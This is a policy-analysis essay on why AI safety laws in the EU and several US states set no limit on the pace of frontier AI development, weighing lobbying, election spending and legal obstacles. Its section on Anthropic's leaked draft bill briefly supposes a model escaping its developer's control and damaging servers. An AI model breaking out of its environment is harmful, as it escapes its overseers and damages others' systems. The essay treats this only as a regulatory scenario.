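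The promise remains in Europe's Code. Under Commitment 4, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release or use based on whether its risks are acceptable.

The state laws mostly dropped it. They require a company's framework to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The ten topics a framework must cover do not include the decision to train a model, so a company can cover them all without saying when it would stop development.

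California's legislators copied the list of topics from the companies' frameworks and let the companies decide what to write under each one, so it would be unfair to read this as a deliberate attack on pausing. But someone did choose those topics, and chose to cover release and internal use rather than training.

Even if legislators had copied the promises in full, the laws would not have limited pace, because a pause of this kind ends as soon as the company has adequate safeguards. None of these documents sets a maximum rate of growth.

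### How far copying explains the choice

A rule is much easier to pass when companies' existing practices provide a template. Legislative staff don't need to invent tests for bioweapons risk or decide which model needs which safeguard. If a company objects that a safety framework is impossible to write, the bill's supporters can point to one that a competitor, or the company itself, has already published. Complying also takes little extra work for a company that already has a framework.

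A limit on pace had none of these advantages. Its sponsors could not have pointed to a company that had tried one. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait on 30 November 2026, nearly five months after Illinois, the last of the three states, enacted its law. So legislators who preferred to start from what companies already did would have chosen minimums and disclosure even if they did not object to slower progress.

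Companies' existing frameworks may also have narrowed legislators' ambitions. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both centred on a written safety protocol, and their sponsors added prohibitions, larger fines and, in some versions, audits. The sponsors strengthened what companies were already doing instead of starting from how to control the speed of development.

But a missing template can't be the whole reason these laws don't limit pace, because China wrote its own standard and didn't limit pace either. It issued its measures in July 2023, two months before the first company framework existed, and they didn't follow the later Western model.

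Legislators were also willing to go beyond existing practice, imposing incident deadlines, whistleblower protections and, in Illinois, compulsory audits. The text of the SAFE AI Act lets a regulator require bounds on growth. It was published two days after Anthropic announced its wait, which is hardly enough time for the drafters to have copied it. A legislature that wanted a limit could have given a regulator a similarly open-ended power years earlier.

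Governments had partly shaped company practice. The White House and the hosts of the Seoul summit asked for these promises, and the companies knew that legislation might follow. Some of what legislators later copied was therefore what their own governments had requested and the companies had written up. Those governments could have asked for a coordinated limit on growth in 2023, but they asked for tests and documents instead.

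Copying from company practices best explains the form of the laws, especially why the states let companies write their own standards. It is a much weaker explanation for why legislators settled for that form. The California and New York legislatures each first passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, a prohibition that no company's voluntary framework could impose on a competitor. The states enacted weaker laws, much closer to what companies already did, only after Newsom vetoed California's bill and Hochul demanded a rewrite of New York's.

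## Industry lobbying as an explanation

Newsom's veto and Hochul's rewrite both came after months of pressure from technology companies and investors, so lobbying is an obvious possible explanation. But it explains the missing limits on pace only if, without industry pressure, at least one of the laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois would have restricted how fast capabilities or training compute could grow. Evidence that lobbying weakened the laws doesn't establish this, because a law could be far stricter than SB 53 and still set no limit on pace.

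Lobbying could have kept limits on pace out of these laws in two ways. Companies could have persuaded legislators to delete a limit from a draft, in which case an earlier version of the bill would contain it. Or legislators could have never drafted a limit because they expected strong industry opposition.

### The campaigns in California

In June 2024 Meta warned Wiener in a letter that SB 1047 would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights and that it relied on standards that did not exist. Google also wrote against the bill. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, collected signatures from more than a hundred of them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a campaign website and hired a lobbyist close to Newsom.

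OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on 21 August, a week before the Assembly voted. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. The bill did not limit the pace of development. If companies fought its duty of reasonable care by arguing that it would slow them down, a sponsor could expect them to fight an actual limit at least as hard.

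Members of Congress from Wiener's own party also opposed the bill. On 15 August eight House Democrats from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. They thought it focused on hypothetical catastrophes at the expense of harms AI was already causing. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed" the next day. Several of these members represented districts where technology companies employ many people, so it is hard to tell how much of their opposition came from lobbying and how much from conviction.

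The industry was divided over the bill. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to it, said California should probably pass it. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign it.

Amodei gave an account of these fights in a December 2026 post, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He recalls that Anthropic quickly concluded that all the big companies hated SB 1047 far more than they hated ordinary legislation, and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them was willing to be neutral. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, didn't count as big. Amodei says he wrote most of the company's letter proposing amendments himself and then tried to talk the rest of the industry out of its opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the other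 companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. He also says that one investor made Mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

His account of SB 53 is similar. Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft, which was one input to the bill, but the bill's writers had to compromise until at least one large developer besides Anthropic would stay neutral.

Amodei has an interest in this account because it presents Anthropic's requests to weaken SB 1047 as realism. But the other companies' letters support his claim that they were hostile. If he is right about the neutrality condition, it gave the large developers a near-veto over the text. A limit on pace would have had no chance under that condition in 2024 or 2025, when no large developer was asking for one.

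### New York and the campaign against Alex Bores

The lobbying against the RAISE Act looked modest at first. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes Meta and IBM, ran online advertisements against the bill in late 2025. It spent about $17,000 to $25,000 on them, based on the spending ranges in Meta's advertising library.

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, had far more money. Super PACs are campaign groups that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides the states. In November 2025 it chose as its first target Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress.

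Hochul proposed her rewrite a few weeks later. One of Lapowsky's sources suspected that the attacks on Bores had scared her, and the timing fits, though her office denied that donations influence its decisions. The network could not have caused the Legislature to drop the audit requirement between March and June 2025, because it did not exist yet. The March bill already lacked a limit on pace, and its sponsors wrote it before any of this spending.

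Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, based on federal records.

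Bores finished second. The side supporting him outspent the side opposing him by almost two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected regulation. Legislators may still have taken the race as a warning. Bores had sponsored a safety minimum as a state legislator and faced millions of dollars in hostile advertising the next time he ran for office. Any legislator considering a cap on training compute could expect the same.

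### Brussels

OpenAI started lobbying the EU before it released ChatGPT. In a paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, which TIME obtained and published the following June, the company argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It wanted the heavy duties to fall on companies that used general-purpose models for risky purposes. The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and set separate duties for foundation models, an approach OpenAI supported. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat two days later.

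Mistral AI had better access to the French government. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company, held shares in it and argued publicly that the EU AI Act could put it out of business. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the EU to regulate products that use AI, not the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy took much the same position in a joint paper in November 2023. In February 2024, after EU governments had approved the final deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament complained about the partnership because they had repeatedly been told about the need to protect an independent European champion.

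The companies then turned to the Code of Practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, objected that the largest developers got separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had fewer chances to speak. In March 2025 the drafters moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every signatory had to assess to a list of risks signatories might need to consider. In early July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to the Act's main duties, including those for general-purpose models, but the Commission refused.

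Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Act also binds companies that did not sign, so Meta's refusal changed how it has to demonstrate compliance more than the standard it has to meet.

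Companies in Europe fought over whether the rules for models should be binding, who should have to follow them, which risks they should cover and when they should take effect. They had no need to fight a limit on pace, because none of the EU institutions had proposed one.

### The 2026 midterms

In the November 2026 congressional elections, money largely from AI companies and their investors supported both sides of the argument about regulation. The table compares the two main networks, using figures from Stan and from Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*.

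| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to an affiliated non-profit; Anthropic's staff |
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national law overriding the states | Binding safeguards for frontier developers |
| Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |
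| Competitive general-election races | Lost all three it chose | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |

Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by AI-focused groups on the industry's side and $44.4 million by groups that want more safeguards or limits on the industry's power. Stan cites a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. On either count, the groups seeking light regulation did not dominate the spending.

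The AI groups' election results were bad. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and he suggests that the companies had noticed how unpopular they were. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together and finds that the side they backed lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

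Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's support. But more than 40 House seats changed hands in a Democratic wave, and Gage warns that this makes it hard to tell what the money achieved. Public First's own record suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

These networks can't have shaped the EU Act or SB 1047, because the first of them launched in August 2025. They could have influenced the final months of SB 53, Hochul's rewrite and the Illinois law. They became less frightening after their losses in November, and Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

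### What voters say about a slowdown

Most Americans polled were willing to slow AI development, so fear of voters doesn't explain why legislators avoided limits on pace. In a summer 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72 percent of American voters said they would rather slow AI development down, and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. In 2025, Gallup asked about a trade-off closer to actual legislation. Eighty percent of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 percent preferred speed with fewer rules.

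Such polls probably overstate the demand for a legal limit. People can tell a pollster that AI should slow down without giving anything up, and the questions didn't mention a cap on compute, what it might cost, or what China would do. Gallup's respondents were also endorsing safety rules that happen to cause delay, rather than a limit on growth. Until recently few people voted on the issue, so legislators risked very little by ignoring these majorities but could face a well-funded opponent if they annoyed the companies.

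By November 2026 voters cared more about AI. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that much of this concern was about data centres. Voters rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. These measures are the nearest Americans have come to voting directly on an input to AI development, but each affects only one locality, so a company blocked in one town can try another.

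### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had asked for regulation more often than its competitors, so the draft is a useful test of what a sympathetic company puts on paper. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if:

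1. the risk was foreseeable and imminent
2. it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people
3. it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control
4. the Commerce Department persuaded a federal court to issue the order

The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim. It would have to consider how the order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

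Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must cover in its safety framework. A high figure there mainly means that the company writes about fewer risks. Under Anthropic's draft, however, the government would have to prove in court that harm on this scale was imminent before it could stop anything. If a model broke out of its test environment three times and damaged a few companies' servers each time, officials might reasonably want to stop its developer from using it, but they would have to convince a judge that the next escape was about to cause a disaster hundreds of times worse.

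The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or for what counted as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest and cheapest audits. Hashim did credit the draft with good provisions on security and on the risks of automated AI research.

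Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws so it was clearer that states could, for example, set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He thought the damage thresholds should probably be reconsidered. He defended a meaningful role for the courts in blocking models because the power to halt a model could be abused, and said the government would keep its export controls and national security powers.

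Mowshowitz objected that the government must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He thinks Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

Amodei conceded in his December post that the draft, which he said he had not read himself, overrode state law too broadly and that the company shouldn't have packaged it to look like a complete bill. But he defended making the government justify itself to a court. He argued that an agency that can block any model at will may never develop a rigorous process, and may end up approving more models than an agency that has to explain its decisions. That could be true of an agency that reviews every model, but having to justify decisions in court doesn't help much if the agency rarely gets there because the case is too hard to prove.

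The draft had no limit on pace, although Anthropic was still circulating it a month after Amodei publicly called for one. Cimino said the ideas in Amodei's essay were so new that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. This is plausible, since Amodei published his proposal for a waiting period only at the end of November. The episode also shows that a public call for pacing can be far from text a legislator could introduce. Amodei now says Anthropic will support bills with waiting periods but may not draft another bill itself.

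### Could lobbying have removed a limit?

Audits, liability and bars on release repeatedly disappeared from American bills while companies were campaigning against them. This pattern strongly suggests that companies and their allies got these provisions removed, though nobody can prove that a particular letter caused a particular deletion.

None of the drafts contained a limit on pace, so lobbying did not remove one. The closest provision was SB 1047's early ban on training dangerous models. Lobbying by the California Chamber of Commerce may have helped to remove that ban, but it would not have held back a developer with adequate safeguards.

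Sponsors may still have left limits out because they expected the industry to oppose them. Matthew Crenson studied a similar problem in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), which compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean air law in 1949. Gary, where US Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962, although the company had done little open lobbying. Crenson concluded that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda. He could detect this only because he had a second town for comparison.

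A similar comparison for AI gives the lobbying explanation little support. Illinois and most EU countries are home to none of the leading developers, but neither Illinois nor the EU institutions proposed a limit on pace. This is weaker evidence than Crenson's, because AI companies lobby well beyond their home states and Illinois copied most of its law from California.

The first drafts of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act were much tougher than what California and New York eventually enacted, but neither limited pace. The sponsors included provisions they must have known companies would fight. Legislators often ask for more than they expect to get, so a limit on pace would have been a natural demand to make and then trade away. The sponsors may have thought it would make the rest of the bill look extreme, but it is at least as likely that they weren't seeking one.

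The sponsors' public statements also don't support the lobbying explanation. Wiener published an outline of his plans in September 2023, before there was a bill for the industry to oppose, and it relied on safe development, security and disclosure. Both he and Gounardes presented their bills as compatible with fast progress, and neither is known to have said that he wanted a limit on pace and gave it up. Their silence doesn't settle the matter, because politicians have reasons not to admit to such a concession.

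Most advocacy groups also left out limits on pace, though they had no need to keep a large developer neutral. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, twenty organisations asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, and two of the groups that had sponsored SB 1047. They called these demands a minimum and did not ask for a limit on pace. They may have left it out because they guessed that Congress would not accept it. Still, if even the groups that most wanted strong rules did not ask for a limit, legislators probably would not have enacted one even without industry lobbying.

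### Regulatory capture and the companies that ask for limits

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers the rules to serve itself at the public's expense. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named direct advocacy. Agenda-setting includes influencing which problems and solutions policymakers think are worth discussing. If companies taught legislators to think of AI safety as a matter of tests and frameworks, they could have kept limits on pace out of the bills without arguing against them. This is the best version of the lobbying explanation, because it doesn't require sponsors to have secretly wanted a limit. But the interviews record experts' beliefs about influence in general and don't trace it to any particular law.

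Critics also worry about the opposite kind of capture, in which leading companies ask for rules that hold back their rivals. Leading the Future's supporters believe that regulation entrenches incumbents, according to Gage. Amodei says he read public choice economics, which studies how interest groups use government, to check this argument during the fight over SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI made almost no sense.

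Whether a limit on pace favors the leading company depends on its design. Suppose the leader trains its largest model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a rival uses 10^26. If a law allows each company to double its compute every year, after three years they can use 2.4 × 10^27 and 8 × 10^26. The leader can still use three times as much, even if the rival could have raised the money to catch up. A fixed cap of 3 × 10^26 would let the rival catch up. A legislature that takes advice on pacing from the current leaders should therefore look closely at which kind of limit those companies recommend.

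Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits in late 2026, which weakens the theory that the industry alone is blocking them. However, the proposals don't establish a settled industry position. Brockman, who co-signed OpenAI's, is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic as chilly. The companies still disagree about much milder rules. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that it has divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI.

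## Legal feasibility as an explanation

Legislators may have left out limits on pace because they doubted courts would uphold them. A US state, the EU and Congress have very different powers, so this explanation could hold for only some of them. Courts could also strike down disclosure duties and release bans, so the explanation works only if limits on pace are legally riskier than the rules these legislatures passed.

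### State laws and interstate commerce

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read this power as also limiting the states, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, a state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones or unduly burden interstate trade.

The most important recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which pork producers challenged a California law against selling meat from pigs that had too little room to turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states bear most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law treats farmers in and outside California alike, but they wanted an almost automatic rule against state laws that in practice control business in other states. The Court refused,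 noting that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders.

The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down even an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Five of the nine justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, and six thought judges could weigh that burden against a law's moral and health benefits. The producers lost this argument narrowly, because Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed about the burden but did not think a court could weigh it against those benefits.

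Lawyers disagree about what this means for AI. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) considers the Commerce Clause case against laws like the RAISE Act weak. These laws don't favour local companies, and the *Pike* court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. States have long had more freedom to regulate safety. Andreessen Horowitz's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that some state proposals impose costs on interstate commerce that substantially outweigh their benefits. Bullock replies that weighing these costs and benefits is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislators.

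The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* defends state AI laws by arguing that online companies can now adapt their products to each state. In the 1990s they couldn't tell where their users were, so obeying one state's law meant changing the service for the whole country. This defence works well for a transparency report or a content filter but badly for a limit on pace, because a company can't train the same model at different speeds for different states.

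Suppose California capped training compute at 10^27 FLOP, and the hypothetical developer wanted to train with 1.5 × 10^27 next year. California could write the cap in at least three ways:

1. It could cap training that takes place in California. This is the safest version in court, but the developer could train in Texas.
2. It could cap the compute behind any model sold in California, much as it regulates pork. *Ross* offers this version decent support. But the developer could train the bigger model anyway, sell it in 49 states and keep selling Californians last year's model.
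3. It could shut out of its market any company that exceeds the cap anywhere. This might slow the developer down, but the state would be using its market to control what companies do in the rest of the country, including with models that no Californian ever uses. A court would be most likely to strike down this version.

An essay on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, argues that *Ross* doesn't protect state rules on frontier model development. Farmers can afford to build new pens for the Californian market, but an AI company would have to train a second frontier model. At $1 per hour for an A100 chip, a model at the 10^27 cap would cost about $880 million. Companies keep older models on sale and could offer one of those instead, which weakens the argument, but a company that can do this has no reason to slow down.

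The state limits on pace most likely to survive in court would therefore slow companies the least. A disclosure law doesn't have this problem, because when a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California law, people everywhere can read it.

### Free speech

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a law that forces a company to publish something can violate it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a business has to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services. They are stricter when the subject is contested. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

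SB 53 makes developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk, a subject many people also consider contested. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* warns that the federal government may challenge New York's disclosure and framework duties as compelled speech that imposes a state's "ideological" safety standards. New York could reply that the duties concern product safety and that the company decides what its framework promises. That is a good answer, but no court is known to have ruled on it.

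A limit on pace raises the separate question of whether training a model counts as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order barring a website from spreading a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A rule aimed at what code does must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A cap on training compute has a good chance of passing this test, since it applies regardless of the content of the model's output.

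A developer's best counterargument might come from *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers use. The developer could argue that a state likewise can't single out the computation that produces a chatbot. But Minnesota had no reason for its tax except revenue, whereas a state limiting compute would be trying to prevent cyberattacks and mass casualties.

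Disclosure duties compel speech directly, so fear of a First Amendment challenge would be a strange reason to choose them over a limit on pace. A limit would be most vulnerable to such a challenge if it stopped developers from publishing model weights, because that would be much closer to an ordinary restriction on publishing.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells officials to act against state AI laws until one exists. But a president can't override state law by executive order, as Bullock explains. Preemption requires an act of Congress, or an agency to which Congress has given that power. The order therefore relies on indirect means:

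- The Attorney General sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and withholds some broadband money from the states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. Bullock doubts it has the authority, because it regulates telecommunications and AI isn't a telecommunications service.
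- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws.

The lawsuits so far have not targeted frontier safety laws. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its law against algorithmic discrimination, raising compelled speech, interstate commerce, vagueness and equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later, but its announcement mentioned only equal protection. The executive order had suggested using the Commerce Clause, and xAI's suit already did, so the department may have considered that argument weak. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed the law by July.

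In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on apps that generate fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department is not known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. A leaked draft of the executive order criticised SB 53 by name, but the signed version didn't. In February 2026, two House Republicans asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported.

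Bullock expected the threat to funding to influence states more than the lawsuits. The money comes from a $42 billion programme for rural broadband, and the order targets the part that states don't need for building networks. A state that sued to recover its share would have a decent argument that Congress never tied broadband money to AI policy. In a similar case in November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against the Transportation Department for attaching immigration conditions to its grants. But the broadband statute lets courts overturn funding decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, and a state could wait years for its money even if it won.

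About $20 billion in rural broadband funds was on hold by the end of June 2026, and the official in charge told Congress she had made "no final decision" on linking the money to state AI laws (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In October the administration used a similar threat against California's internet regulations. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the state could have a $1.42 billion broadband grant only if it stopped enforcing those regulations for 14 years.

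The order came too late to explain most of the states' choices. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 before it was issued, and New York's legislators had already voted for the RAISE Act. It could have affected only the last week of Hochul's negotiations. The order didn't deter Illinois, where Pritzker signed SB 315 in July even though Illinois and California had been the only states still waiting in June for federal approval of their main broadband plans.

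### Attempts in Congress to override the states

Congress clearly has the power to preempt state AI laws and has tried several times. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them as part of a large tax and budget bill. Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* describes how the Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of receiving broadband money. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

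Obernolte and Trahan made a more careful attempt in June 2026 with a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate their use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* reports that the sponsors planned to replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with similar federal duties, which state attorneys general could still enforce.

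A state limit on pace would clearly fall under that ban, because it would regulate how companies develop models. A state could perhaps still ban the release of a dangerous model, since release is a form of deployment. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into a federal maximum. The draft also met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

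Three senators revived the idea in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes their talks on a bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. By December none of these attempts had become law, and the three main frontier AI bills then before Congress would have left stronger state laws in place.

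The threat of preemption could still have made states more cautious. A sponsor might reasonably worry that a limit on pace would provoke Congress into overriding every state AI law, including the milder ones.

### Restrictions on data centres

States and local governments are on much safer legal ground when they regulate land use. The Supreme Court upheld zoning in *Euclid v. Ambler Realty* (1926), and a town that refuses a data centre uses the same power as one that refuses a factory. Voters used this power in the November 2026 ballot measures. Even Trump's executive order says that its proposed federal law should not preempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from general permitting reforms.

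A state could therefore legally restrict an important input to AI development by limiting the size or electricity use of new data centres, though many states would have to do so before AI development slowed much. None of the three states' frontier laws included such limits.

Legal doubt only partly explains the states' choice. It gives them a good reason not to cap training outside their borders. But California's and New York's legislatures both voted to ban the release of dangerous models, which could also have been challenged in court as a burden on interstate commerce. Their records don't show that they considered a limit on pace and dropped it on legal advice, and Newsom raised no constitutional objection in his veto message. California's Attorney General, who would have to defend such a limit in court, is now among those proposing one.

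### The EU's treaties

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that harmonise national rules to improve the internal market. Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate dangerous products. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a broad ban on tobacco advertising because much of it did nothing to help trade between member states.

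The Court has since read Article 114 more permissively. It upheld caps on mobile roaming charges in 2010 and a ban on menthol cigarettes in 2016. Article 114 can therefore support caps and prohibitions if differing national rules obstruct trade or are likely to. The EU could argue that a single limit on models sold in Europe would prevent the member states from adopting 27 different ones.

A limit would also have to be proportionate, meaning suited to its purpose and no stricter than necessary. A developer could argue that testing and safeguards would protect the public with less burden on developers, and that a cap on training in Europe would achieve little while the leading companies train their models in the United States. The second argument would be hard to answer if the cap covered only European data centres, but easier if it covered every model sold in the EU. In complex technical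 fields the Court usually overturns the legislature only when a measure is "manifestly inappropriate", so a well-reasoned limit would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge.

Article 114 is a weaker basis for rules on models that never reach the market. A company that uses a model only to build its successor isn't trading in that model, and limits on recursive self-improvement are aimed at this use. But the EU has other powers, such as the environmental powers it uses to regulate laboratory work with genetically modified microbes, whether or not anyone plans to sell the result.

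The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. The security exclusion reflects the treaties, which leave national security to the member states, so an EU limit couldn't bind a government building its own military model. The research exclusion was more of a political choice. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, but laboratories can still be regulated, as they are under the rules on microbes.

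Legal doubt helps explain why the Act focuses on models that companies put on the market, but it explains very little about why no EU institution proposed a limit for those models.

### What Congress could do

Congress has the strongest legal position of the three. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a penalty against Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who planted 23 acres of wheat when his federal allotment was 11.1. Filburn said the extra wheat was for his own farm, but the Court reasoned that farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it, and together they affect the national price. It applied the same reasoning to home-grown marijuana in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005).

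If Congress can limit how much wheat a farmer grows for his own animals, it can probably limit how much compute a company uses to train a model, even one kept for internal research. The Court has set limits on this power, for example when it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools in 1995, but that law didn't regulate an economic activity, whereas a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is clearly an economic activity.

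The Constitution lets Congress leave the numerical limit to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, which has been an easy test to pass. In 2001 the Supreme Court upheld an instruction to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A law that told a regulator to limit growth in capabilities "as needed to prevent catastrophic risk" would probably pass too, though some justices want a stricter test.

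Two other doctrines make it important for Congress to write clearly. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency can't claim a power of vast economic importance from vague language in an old statute. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An existing agency therefore could not simply announce a cap on training compute. Both doctrines limit agencies, and Congress can satisfy them by granting the power in plain words.

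Congress has written such limits before. In 2020 it ordered an 85 percent cut over about 15 years in the production and use of hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases that warm the climate. It told the Environmental Protection Agency to divide the shrinking total among companies. Legal doubt does almost nothing to explain why Congress hasn't passed a limit on AI.

### Release approvals without a statute

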